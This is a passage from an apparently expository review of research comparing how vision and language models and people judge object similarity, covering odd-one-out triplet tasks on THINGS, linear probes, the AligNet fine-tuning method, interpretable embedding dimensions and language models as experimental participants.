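Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the objects themselves, assigning two thirds to training and one third to testing, and discarded any triplet with objects from both sets. To do well on this test, a probe must learn something that applies to objects it wasn't trained on. They repeated the procedure three times with different splits. A random triplet falls entirely into the training set with probability (2/3)³, or 30 percent, and entirely into the test set with probability (1/3)³, or 4 percent. About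 two thirds of the data were therefore discarded, leaving about 433,000 training choices and 54,000 test choices.

The gains were large for some networks. CLIP ViT-L/14 rose from 46.7 to 60.6 percent, and all the image–text and JFT-3B models reached about 60 to 61.5 percent. Networks trained on ImageNet labels alone scored at most 57 percent. The correlation with naming accuracy remained weak, at about 0.22.

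The probes also substantially improved agreement on the two multi-arrangement datasets. Muttenthaler and colleagues applied each *W* without further fitting and compared similarity matrices with RSA. Because these datasets had different images, different participants and a different task, the improvement is good evidence that the probes learned something general about how people compare objects, and not just the habits of online workers doing the triplet task.

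Even the best probed networks fell short of VICE, which predicts about 64 percent of choices. The image–text models scored about the same as one another even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the gap. The comparison somewhat favors VICE, however, because it can only predict choices about photographs it was fitted to, while the probes had to work on new objects.

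### What the gain means

A linear probe can strengthen, weaken and combine features, but it cannot restore a distinction that the representation has lost. If the invented network had only its green unit, the lizard and the fern would both have the value 4, and no *W* could separate them. So when a probe predicts choices about new objects, the representation must contain information that separates them roughly as people do. The network's own distances weighted that information too little or other information too much.

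A probe can extract information that may have little effect on what the network does. By multiplying a feature by a large number, the probe can make it decide which images count as similar, even if it hardly affected the original distances. Zero-shot accuracy therefore measures the network's existing geometry, whereas accuracy with a probe applies to a geometry that researchers can construct from it using human answers.

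The difference becomes a serious problem when researchers use probes to decide which network is most like a person. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted probes for 20 networks to about 4.5 million THINGS choices. They also changed the penalty on *W* so that it penalized changes to the network's original geometry. Several very different networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the rest.

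To find out whether the best score identifies the right network, they ran a simulation in which the right answer was known:

1. Fit a probe to the human choices for each of the 20 networks.
2. Pick one of the probed networks and let it generate artificial answers, with as much random disagreement as people show.
3. Fit new probes for all 20 networks to the artificial answers.
4. Check whether the network that generated the answers also predicts new ones best.

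The network that had generated the answers ranked first less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand training answers, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 percent of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. The mistakes were systematic, with one version of CLIP often ranking first on answers that another network had generated. Restricting every network to 500 features, so that all the probes had the same number of parameters, didn't help.

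The transformation itself seems to be the cause. After probing, every network's geometry moved towards that of VICE, and the networks that moved furthest were the hardest to recover. Probes with fewer parameters preserved more differences between networks but predicted human choices less well. In a larger set of 30 networks, the best-scoring network had the right kind of training objective only 74 percent of the time.

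This weakens some of the 2022 conclusions more than others. The weak correlation with naming accuracy and the small effect of architecture both appear in the zero-shot scores, where no probe could have hidden the differences. The advantage of image–text models is clear only with a probe. A lead of more than three points for a whole group of models probably reflects a real difference, but the order within the group is unreliable because the best scores differ by only tenths of a point. The simulation was also an easier test than human data, because the true source of the answers was always among the candidates, and the human mind is not.

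### The dimensions of VGG-16

A single score, with or without a probe, can't show which properties a network uses to group objects. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) computed a network's choices, fitted the same kind of embedding to them as to human choices, and compared the two sets of dimensions.

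The researchers chose VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier that vision scientists often use as a model of human vision. They computed its choices for 20 million random triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, measuring similarity with dot products between penultimate-layer activations. For people, they used the 4.7 million THINGS choices. They used VICE to fit an embedding to each set of choices, starting from 150 dimensions and removing those that mattered for fewer than five objects. They ran the fitting 32 times with different random starts and kept the most reproducible run.

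The network ended up with 70 dimensions and people with 68, but the content of the dimensions was quite different. Two raters looked at the highest-scoring images for each dimension without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They classified each dimension as semantic (about what things are), visual (about how they look), mixed or unclear. They agreed on 82 percent of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest.

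Most human dimensions were semantic, such as those for animals or food. The network had semantic dimensions too, but far more of its dimensions were visual or mixed, such as round, green or stringy. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP. The raters all worked in the researchers' laboratory, but a separate analysis of the dimensions with a text model found a similar pattern.

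A network trained to name objects can rely heavily on appearance because ImageNet categories can often be told apart by colour, shape and texture. Training does not reward it for also representing that two categories are both food. The result also depends on how VGG-16's own distances weight appearance and meaning. A probe raises the network's agreement with people from 52 to 56 percent, so the network probably contains some information about meaning that those distances underweight.

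### When similar dimensions diverge

Many of the network's dimensions had obvious names, and Mahner and colleagues tested whether the names were right. They first trained a regression to predict each dimension from the network's activations, so that they could score new images. Then they tried three approaches:

- They used Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a result. The maps highlighted parts that fitted the names.
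- They used an image generator, StyleGAN-XL, to produce pictures with the highest possible score on a dimension. They began with 100,000 random images, kept the best, and adjusted them step by step to raise the score. The results generally looked like what the name described.
- They changed the colour, shape or background of individual photographs. The scores on the relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected.

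All three tests supported the apparent meanings of the network's dimensions. However, the tests involved only the network, and comparing it with people produced a different result.

The similarity matrices for people and VGG-16 correlated at 0.55. The researchers paired each human dimension with the network dimension that resembled it most. Correlations reached 0.80 for the best pairs and were progressively lower for the rest. Zheng and colleagues found much closer matches when they refitted their human map, so instability in the fitting is unlikely to explain most of the mismatch between VGG-16 and people.

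Paired human and network dimensions disagreed on some images. The human dimension for animals consistently gave them high scores, but the network's matching dimension gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages, wire mesh and various natural objects. Perhaps the network had learned what tends to surround animals in photographs. The human dimension for string contained string-like things, while the network's version included other objects, possibly because they were thin and curved.

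The highest-scoring images for such a pair of dimensions can look almost the same, so naming a dimension from its top images is risky. The generated pictures have a similar weakness because they also show only what produces the highest scores. For example, the pictures generated for an "animals and cages" dimension could show only convincing animals.

People and the network also made many of the same choices for different reasons. These choices would count as full agreement in odd-one-out accuracy. To find the dimension most relevant to each triplet, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from each embedding and identified the one whose removal most changed the probability of the choice. Across 10 million random triplets, the most relevant dimension was usually semantic for people, and more often visual or mixed for VGG-16. For example, given a hammer, an orange and a tomato,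 people might leave out the hammer because the other two are food, while a network might leave it out because the other two are round.

As with SPoSE, the fitting method shapes the dimensions, so they may not be properties that people or networks use. The study shows that human and network choices require different descriptions when the same method produces both descriptions. This finding holds even if neither people nor networks use these dimensions, but it doesn't show that the descriptions match what happens inside either system.

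### Dimensions that many networks share

VGG-16 is an old network, and its dimensions might be unique to it. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended the approach to 162 vision models to find which dimensions recur across models. They computed each model's similarity matrix for 22,248 THINGS photographs and reduced it to 50 non-negative dimensions, giving 8,100 dimensions in total.

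To score a dimension, they looked for its counterpart in each of the other models, without letting two dimensions share a counterpart. They squared the cosine similarity of each pair, averaged the squares over the other models and corrected for chance. The resulting universality score is near 1 if nearly every model has the dimension and near 0 if only one does. The highest score was 0.54, compared with a typical 0.84 when they repeated the analysis on the same model, so even the most widely shared dimensions differ a good deal between models.

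The researchers then split each model's dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 most specific, and used each half alone to predict about 4.6 million human choices. On average, the universal half predicted 42 percent correctly and the specific half 37 percent. Chance is 33 percent, so the universal half was more than twice as far above chance as the specific half. Both figures are low partly because each uses only half of a model's dimensions. Models whose dimensions were more universal on average also matched human choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Universality was unrelated to naming accuracy or the number of parameters.

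The shared dimensions also made more sense to people. Online participants looked at the top images for 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Eighty percent of the most universal dimensions had at least some semantic content. So although VGG-16 has a visual bias, the dimensions that different networks share are largely semantic.

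*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in six vision transformers, including DINOv3 and SigLIP. Participants saw examples of what activates a feature inside a network, then clicked where they thought it would respond in a new photograph. They predicted the location better for networks that agreed more with human judgments on THINGS (a rank correlation of 0.84), while a network's naming accuracy was not significantly related to how well people predicted. The study tested many correlations on only six networks, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

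Zero-shot scores may be so low partly because a network's own distances give a lot of weight to specific dimensions, which hardly help to predict human choices. In the 162 models, these dimensions contributed about as much to the similarity matrix as universal ones did. A probe could raise accuracy simply by shrinking them, although Mahner and colleagues did not test this.

Shared dimensions might also look human because of the training data. Most of these models learned from photographs that people took, and often from categories that people named, so they may have learned human categories from them. The evidence for this is mixed. Models that sorted objects more cleanly by category agreed better with people, but when the researchers adjusted for this, the correlation between universality and human choices fell only from 0.76 to 0.58.

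The training task had a large effect within one family of ResNet-50 networks, which were trained on the same images for different tasks. Those that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one that removed noise from images had the least. The paper concludes that no single design choice explains universality, which may still be right for the whole collection of models. The researchers also point out that their models lean towards tasks that people find useful.

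A more direct test is to make a network more human-like and see how its dimensions change. Other researchers had further trained nine models to match human similarity judgments. These models averaged 57.9 percent accuracy on the odd-one-out task, compared with 48.0 percent for the originals, and universality was higher in eight of the nine.

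## Training image models on human choices

The THINGS choices can also serve as training data. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further. This changes the network itself, unlike a linear probe, which transforms the network's finished representations. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, fine-tuned a range of image models with a method called AligNet.

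Fine-tuning directly on the human choices does not work well, because they cover only one photograph of each of 1,854 objects. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested this on two networks in a longer preprint with the same title. Direct training nearly always made the networks worse at recognising ImageNet categories from one example. Even on THINGS, the directly trained networks matched human choices less well than the AligNet versions did, apparently because they had overfitted to the particular photographs. AligNet avoids this by fitting one model to the human choices and using it to answer millions of new triplets.

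### From human choices to ten million triplets

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the models that learn from it are the students. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fit the teacher to people. The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, an image–text model like CLIP. The researchers fitted a linear probe to its representations, but the target was not the choice one worker had made. It was VICE's estimate of how people would divide among the three options. The probe raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.24 to 61.7 percent, with a noise ceiling that the paper puts at 66.67 percent.
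2. Sort ImageNet into clusters. A standard algorithm divides about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters, according to their positions in the teacher's adjusted space.
3. Draw 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
4. Label the triplets. The softmax formula turns the teacher's three similarities into a probability for each choice. These are called soft labels because they record how clear the choice is as well as which option comes first.
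5. Train each student to reproduce the soft labels, a process called distillation. A penalty keeps the student's internal settings close to their original values, so that it does not lose what it had already learned.

If *p* is the teacher's probability for one of the three choices and *q* is the student's, the loss for a triplet is

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

added up over the three choices. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student's are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The loss is 0.39 − 0.11 − 0.09, or about 0.19. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. With a label that recorded only the first choice, training would keep pushing the student towards complete certainty, even on triplets that divide people.

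The student models had all learned from photographs already. Three were ImageNet classifiers of different sizes (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L), and two were self-supervised (DINOv1 and DINOv2). CapPa had learned to write captions, and a smaller SigLIP had learned to match captions with photographs.

The training rearranged the students' representations to follow human categories more closely. ViT-B originally placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, much like the imaginary Model A in the worked example. Afterwards, it placed them close to other animals.

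### Three levels of similarity

Random triplets of everyday objects seldom test fine distinctions, so the researchers collected a new set of human choices, called Levels. *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) first described it. The final dataset has answers from 473 people, with five answers to each triplet. All the photographs come from ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds and bird species, so the researchers merged its categories into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those.

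Levels has three kinds of triplet:

- coarse-grained, with photographs from three different categories;
- fine-grained, with three photographs from the same category;
- class-boundary, with two photographs from one category and one from another.

People agreed most on class-boundary triplets and answered them fastest, in a median of 2.04 seconds. They took 3.07 seconds on fine-grained triplets and 3.25 on coarse-grained ones.

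The table shows how often each model chose the same image as the majority of the five people, in percent, before and after AligNet training. The last row shows the agreement between people.

| Model | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
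| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| People | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The largest gains were on coarse-grained triplets. The five models of the standard "base" size scored between 36.09 and 57.38 percent before training and between 65.70 and 68.56 percent afterwards. ViT-L went from the lowest score, hardly better than guessing, to the highest.

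All the trained models exceeded the human figure of 61.92 percent on these triplets. They could do so because the human figure is not an upper limit. It is the share of individual answers that matched the majority of the other four people's answers. Suppose four people leave out the fern and one leaves out the cat. A model that leaves out the fern agrees with the majority and scores 100 percent on this triplet. The human figure is 80 percent, because the person who left out the cat disagrees with the other four.

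The same thing happens over many triplets. If 60 percent of people would leave out the fern and the rest would leave out the cat, the fern wins a vote among five random people about 68 percent of the time, so a model that always leaves out the fern scores about 68 percent. A randomly chosen person would match the majority of four others only about 53 percent of the time, with ties broken at random. A score above the human figure means that a model predicts the group's answer better than one member of the group does, not that it judges similarity better than people do. The noise ceiling for THINGS is a different kind of figure because it measures how well the best possible predictor would match individual answers.

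On fine-grained triplets, every trained model stayed below the human figure, and DINOv1 did not improve at all. The other models' improvement is surprising because THINGS has only one photograph per concept and so contains no comparisons within a category. On class-boundary triplets, several models had scored above the human figure before AligNet. Many of them had learned to tell these ImageNet categories apart, so their high scores are weak evidence about similarity.

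Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the models were uncertain about the triplets that people found hard. They measured difficulty for people by response time, and a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is zero when one choice is certain and highest when all three are equally likely. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between response time and entropy was at most 0.18 for the original models and between 0.48 and 0.51 for the trained ones. The preprint's supplement describes the trained models' correlations on these triplets as closer to 0.4. Either value is fairly high, given that disagreement among the five people correlated with their response times at only 0.33.

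The researchers gave the same triplets to two of Google's multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given three pictures and named the odd one out in words, so its choices were stated rather than computed. Flash scored 55.0 percent on coarse-grained triplets, 58.8 on fine-grained and 89.2 on class-boundary ones. Pro scored 61.3, 61.3 and 89.9. The paper concludes that both fall well short of the AligNet models, which is true of coarse-grained triplets, but Pro did better than most AligNet models on fine-grained ones. Google has since released newer models, which may do better.

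### Effects on other tasks

A more human-like arrangement of concepts could also help a network learn new categories. If the network already places lizards close to other animals, one picture of a lizard is a better guide to what "animal" means. In one-shot classification, a simple classifier receives one labelled picture per category and uses the network's representations to sort the rest. AligNet training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The gains varied widely, and DINOv2's accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

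The BREEDS benchmarks test whether a classifier still works under distribution shift, when the test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures. For example, the classifier may learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved every type of model on all four benchmarks. It also raised scores by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier.

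The benefit was less consistent on other robustness tests. With noisy or blurred photographs, and with drawings and sculptures of objects, accuracy rose by less than two points on average, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, gained little or nothing on the robustness tests. The method may therefore help less as the original models improve.

### What the human choices contributed

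The students could have improved only because they received extra training from a large and capable teacher. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure without fitting the teacher to human choices. They called this version UnaligNet.

The human choices clearly improved the models' agreement with people. On coarse-grained triplets, ViT-B's score rose from 36.1 to 56.2 percent with the unaligned teacher and to 67.7 percent with the aligned one. DINOv2's score fell from 57.4 to 49.4 percent with the unaligned teacher but rose to 68.6 percent with the aligned one. Extra training therefore accounts for much of the gain in ViT-B, a weak classifier, but none of the gain in DINOv2.

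In one-shot classification, however, most of the improvement also appeared with the unaligned teacher, so that part came from the teacher's existing knowledge and the distillation method rather than from human similarity judgments. The aligned teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage.

The evidence that human choices helped with distribution shift is less direct. The teacher model improved on BREEDS when the researchers fine-tuned it on the AligNet triplets. It could not have learned anything new about the photographs from its own original version, which suggests that the human adjustment was responsible. The clustering could have contributed too. One-shot accuracy was consistently worse when the researchers drew the triplets completely at random than when they used clusters, although drawing them from ImageNet's own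 categories worked as well as clustering.

The researchers then chose 200 pairs of photographs, each from within one ImageNet category, on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. They asked 49 new participants to rate how similar the contents of each pair were. The ratings correlated with the AligNet model's similarities at 0.64 and with the UnaligNet model's at −0.12. Every participant gave higher ratings on average to the pairs that the AligNet model placed closer together.

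This is strong evidence that the two kinds of training produce different geometries. But it does not measure how well either model matches people in general, because the researchers picked the pairs for extreme disagreement. They also told participants to ignore superficial visual features, and UnaligNet seemed to separate pictures by features of that kind, such as colour and style.

### Teaching models to give reasons

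AligNet's student models learn which pair is most similar, but not which property makes it similar. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to add this information by fine-tuning multimodal language models, mainly from the Qwen3-VL family, to give a reason before each choice.

The training data were built from 80,000 THINGS triplets and the 66 dimensions that SPoSE had found in human choices. The removal method that Mahner and colleagues had used on VGG-16 identified the most relevant dimension for each triplet. Another language model then wrote a short analysis of the three objects in terms of that dimension, such as how each relates to food. The Qwen models learned to produce this analysis, followed by the answer that people had given. The training also included about 229,000 examples of other image tasks, which helped preserve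 the models' general abilities.

On about 454,000 held-out triplets, the smallest model improved from 53.37 to 56.81 percent and the largest from 55.38 to 56.21 percent, with a noise ceiling of 68.74 percent. The models reasoned in writing before every answer. The held-out triplets combine the same 1,854 objects that appear in training, which makes the test easier in one respect. The scores are still lower than those of the AligNet students on THINGS, which were mostly between 60 and 62.5 percent.

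Including reasons with the choices seems to have helped. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 56.63 percent before training, 56.21 after training on the choices alone, and 59.29 after training on choices with reasons. Practice at writing out reasons does not explain the gain, since training the smallest Qwen3-VL model on generic reasoning lowered its accuracy to 47.57 percent.

It is much less certain whether the models learned *why* people choose as they do. E and colleagues used a stronger model to grade a sample of the written analyses. It graded 93 percent as using the assigned dimension, but only 73 percent as factually correct and 70 percent as logically valid. The dimension was also inferred from a fitted map, because nobody asked the workers for their reasons.

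Some of the 66 dimensions also reflect human stereotypes. Two are labelled "feminine (stereotypical)" and "masculine (stereotypical)", and a model trained on people's choices may learn such associations along with the useful ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable in a technical system.

All three sizes of Qwen3-VL gained three to four points on MMMU, a general benchmark of questions about images in many academic subjects, but lost up to 3.6 points on MMBench, a broader test of image understanding. Part of the gain on MMMU may come from the extra training on other image tasks, which the original models had not received.

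### Training on the measure

A model's score on triplet choices is no longer an independent check once researchers have trained it to match those choices. An AligNet student's accuracy on THINGS therefore shows mainly that the training worked. The students never trained on the THINGS photographs, but they copied a teacher that the researchers had fitted to human choices about those photographs. A higher score could partly reflect habits specific to that experiment, such as what online workers notice in three seconds.

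The two multi-arrangement datasets test the models on human judgments from other people, about other pictures and in another task. Training raised the correlation between ViT-B's similarity matrix and the human one from 0.06 to 0.75 on one dataset and from 0.05 to 0.66 on the other. For DINOv2, it rose from 0.49 to 0.74 and from 0.46 to 0.66. Agreement with numerical similarity ratings improved similarly for varied objects. Within single categories, agreement improved for animals and cars but not clearly for fruit, furniture or vegetables.

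Levels is a less independent test. Its participants were new, but its photographs come from the same collection as the students' training triplets, and participants answered the same kind of question as in THINGS.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) includes a further check on ImageNet-HSJ, a set of human judgments that Roads and Love published in 2021. Participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into odd-one-out triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with one the participant had not chosen. This assumes that the two chosen pictures are also more similar to each other than either is to the third, which participants never said. The table compares the results, before any fitting to the new judgments, with those for THINGS.

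| Model | THINGS | ImageNet-HSJ |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 34.9 → 60.5 | 38.6 → 57.9 |
| SigLIP | 43.2 → 62.5 | 47.1 → 57.1 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 → 62.1 | 53.6 → 57.7 |

All three models improved on judgments not used in their training, so the benefits of AligNet generalized beyond one test. But the gains were smaller than on THINGS, by about a quarter for ViT-B and by more than half for DINOv2, so some of the improvement on THINGS may be specific to that dataset. The difference in task could also explain part of the gap, since these scores were computed without the central picture, and Born and colleagues raised accuracy further by including it.

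Brain activity could provide a check that does not depend on stated judgments. E and colleagues compared their models' hidden states with brain scans from a separate study in which four people looked at photographs. They report that the similarity between the hidden states and the scans increased for all four people after training. Before drawing the brain maps, they replaced every decrease with a value close to zero, so the maps can show only improvements. They describe the decreases as tiny.

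Independent tests can show that a trained model agrees with people beyond its training data, but not that it would have done so without training on human choices. To test that, researchers need the scores of the original models, which differ widely. After AligNet training, the students' correlations with human similarities on the first multi-arrangement dataset all lie between 0.74 and 0.75, so researchers can no longer use them to tell which kind of original training produced the more human-like geometry.

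## Language models as participants in the triplet task

A language model can take part in a triplet experiment much as a person does, by reading the question and replying in words. Researchers then don't need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies often keep private. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compare this situation to psychology before modern neuroscience, when researchers could study the mind only through behaviour. Using replies also means that researchers don't have to choose a layer and a similarity measure.

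Researchers have already built recognisable maps from the similarity judgments of models trained largely on text. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 rated the similarity of colours, musical tones and other sensory stimuli. GPT-4's colour ratings produced a map like the human one. In the tone ratings, similarity fell as the interval between tones grew but rose again at an octave, as it does for people.

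However, a reply also depends on how the researcher asks. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor at management, it advised against stereotypes. But when they asked it to match words with "Julia" or "Ben", it often assigned "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben. Different kinds of questions may therefore produce different maps for the same model.

### One model, three tasks

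Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 30 concepts. Half were tools, such as hammer and saw, and half were reptiles and amphibians, such as cobra and toad. The human data came from three tasks:

- In an older Belgian study, 1,003 people listed features of objects in Dutch, and four raters then judged which features applied to which objects.
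- Eighteen online workers in the United States each answered 200 anchored triplets in English, 3,600 in total.
- Ten other workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

GPT-3 did all three tasks. It answered the same triplets as the workers and rated the same pairs. It also listed 580 features and then answered yes or no to whether each concept had each feature. Suresh and colleagues built a similarity structure from each set of answers and compared the structures using the squared Procrustes correlation, the share of the variation in one structure that another accounts for.

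| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that human concepts have a stable core, while a language model may organize concepts differently for each task. They point out that the models compute each word's representation from the surrounding text, so changing the instructions could change the representation.

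The results support a narrower conclusion, that only GPT-3's ratings matched human judgments much less closely. GPT-3's triplets explained 80 percent of the variance in the human triplet structure, and its features explained 89 percent of the variance in the human feature structure. Its features and triplets also agreed with each other as well as people's triplets and ratings did. But its ratings explained only 51 percent of the variance in people's ratings and 14 percent in people's triplets. GPT-3 may have had a fairly stable structure that it could not express as numbers from 1 to 7. Averaging over ten people also removed much of the noise from the human ratings, while GPT-3 apparently rated each pair only once.

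The high figures may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because with 15 tools and 15 reptiles, a map that only separates the two groups already explains much of the variance. The human triplet map showed little structure within either group, and the structure within groups in GPT-3's map looked quite different. The study is therefore a better test of whether GPT-3 separates animals from tools than of whether it places a gecko closer to a chameleon than to a toad.

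Asking some of the models to reason in writing before they answered made their structures more human-like. It improved agreement between tasks for only some of these models, and none came close to the human level of agreement.

### Sixty-six dimensions from a model's choices

Du and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the study used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments on 1,854 objects. It compared people with the text model ChatGPT-3.5 and the multimodal model Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images.

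Du and colleagues fitted a 66-dimensional SPoSE embedding to the choices from each source. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret and included "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". Both models' embeddings aligned strongly with the human embedding. They also aligned with activity patterns in brain regions that respond selectively to certain categories, such as faces and places. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that multimodal models' choices were more consistent with human choices.

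The agreement between the human and model embeddings is the most direct evidence. The match with brain activity is more independent than the number of dimensions or how readable they are, but a map that only separates animals and people from buildings and landscapes might also predict some of the response in brain regions that process faces and places. As with the human map, the number and readability of the dimensions are weak evidence because both depend on the fitting method.

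This result does not contradict the one from Suresh and colleagues. Du and colleagues used a single task, so their experiment could not show whether the models' structure would change in another. On triplets alone, GPT-3 had also come fairly close to people. The other differences make the sizes of the effects hard to compare:

- ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini are later models than GPT-3, and chat training may have made their answers more reliable.
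- The 1,854 objects cover many categories, so broad distinctions such as food against vehicles contribute a great deal to the agreement.
- Millions of answers fix a map much more firmly than 3,600 do.

*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) extended the approach to feelings, using about 5.5 million triplet judgments that Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, made on 2,180 emotional videos. The fitting choices matter here too, because the penalty on non-zero scores was 0.0025 for the models and 0.004 or 0.005 for the two human embeddings. The lower penalty made it easier for the models' embeddings to keep small dimensions.

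### GPT answers as a substitute for human ones

If a model's choices are close enough to human ones, they could replace some of the expensive human data. McKnight and Fyshe (2024) tested this in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments* by giving GPT-3.5 the 1.46 million triplets from the first THINGS dataset. The GPT-3.5 answers cost $722, while the human answers to the same triplets, at half a cent each, would have cost about $7,300.

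GPT-3.5 strongly tended to choose objects in certain positions in the list of three, while people's choices were spread almost evenly over the positions. McKnight and Fyshe therefore put each triplet in all six possible orders and took the most common answer. The prompt in the video study instead included an instruction never to be influenced by a video's number. Reordering is safer because it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

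They then fitted SPoSE embeddings to human answers, to GPT-3.5 answers and to mixtures of the two. They scored each embedding by using RSA to compare it with embeddings fitted to a separate set of 1.46 million human choices. The table's first column gives the share of the human answers they kept. For the last column, they filled the remaining triplets with GPT-3.5 answers.

| Human answers kept | Human answers alone | With GPT-3.5 answers added |
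|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.437 |
| 12.5% | 0.853 | 0.507 |
| 25% | 0.897 | 0.585 |
| 50% | 0.924 | 0.750 |
| 75% | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| 87.5% | 0.933 | 0.926 |
| 100% | 0.933 | – |

A map built from about 183,000 human answers was much better than one built from the same answers plus 1.28 million from GPT-3.5. Much of the noise in human answers cancels out as they accumulate, but the systematic differences between GPT-3.5 and people remain, and they dominate the map when there are enough GPT-3.5 answers.

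Adding GPT-3.5 answers lowered the score only slightly when they made up a quarter of the data. This is reassuring for future online experiments, where some workers may let a chatbot answer for them. The result also depends somewhat on the similarity measure. The scores in the table use dot products. With cosine similarity, adding GPT-3.5 answers still lowered the score when half or less of the human data remained, but when 75 percent remained, the mixture scored slightly higher than the human answers alone (0.774 versus 0.763).

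The score of 0.437 for GPT-3.5 alone is also useful context for the "strong" alignment in the study by Du and colleagues, which used a similar model, the same task and the same kind of embedding. McKnight and Fyshe also found many dimensions similar to human ones, as over half of the 39 they named in the GPT-3.5 embedding had a correlation above 0.5 with a human dimension of similar meaning. Two embeddings can thus share many recognisable dimensions and still differ considerably in their overall similarities.

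Part of the difference comes from the format, since people saw photographs and GPT-3.5 read words. The human dimensions that the GPT-3.5 embeddings reproduced worst included "red", "colorful" and "wood/brownish". The 66 human dimensions in the paper by E and colleagues also include separate ones for white, black and orange.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found a similar weakness when it computed choices on THINGS triplets from language models' representations instead of asking the models for replies. Accuracy stayed below the noise ceiling, and the models appeared to differ from people on visual dimensions.

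### Seventy-seven open models

Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models, ranging from about 100 million to 42 billion parameters, because studies of one or two models cannot show which kinds answer most like people. They chose 128 THINGS concepts, such as lion, banjo and taxi, that varied in familiarity, size, and whether they were living or artificial.

Each model answered about 35,000 random anchored triplets, somewhat more than the sample-size rule requires. The researchers fitted a 30-dimensional map to each model's answers with the crowd kernel and held back a fifth of the answers to check the fit. The human map was the SPoSE embedding of the 4.7 million THINGS choices. The researchers chose 30 dimensions because that many explained over 95 percent of the variance in the human map for these concepts.

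The formula for Procrustes R², after the best rotation, scaling and shift of the model's map, is

R² = 1 − (remaining squared distance) / (total squared distance of the human points from their centre).

If the human points have a total variation of 100 and 51 remains unexplained after the best fit, R² is 0.49. The best open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, achieved an R² of 0.492.

Even an uninformative map should score above zero, because rotating one set of points to best fit another always produces some match. Two unrelated random maps of 128 points spread evenly over 30 dimensions would have an R² of roughly 0.16. The human map is less evenly spread, which lowers this figure, but models that scored around 0.1 may have done little better than chance.

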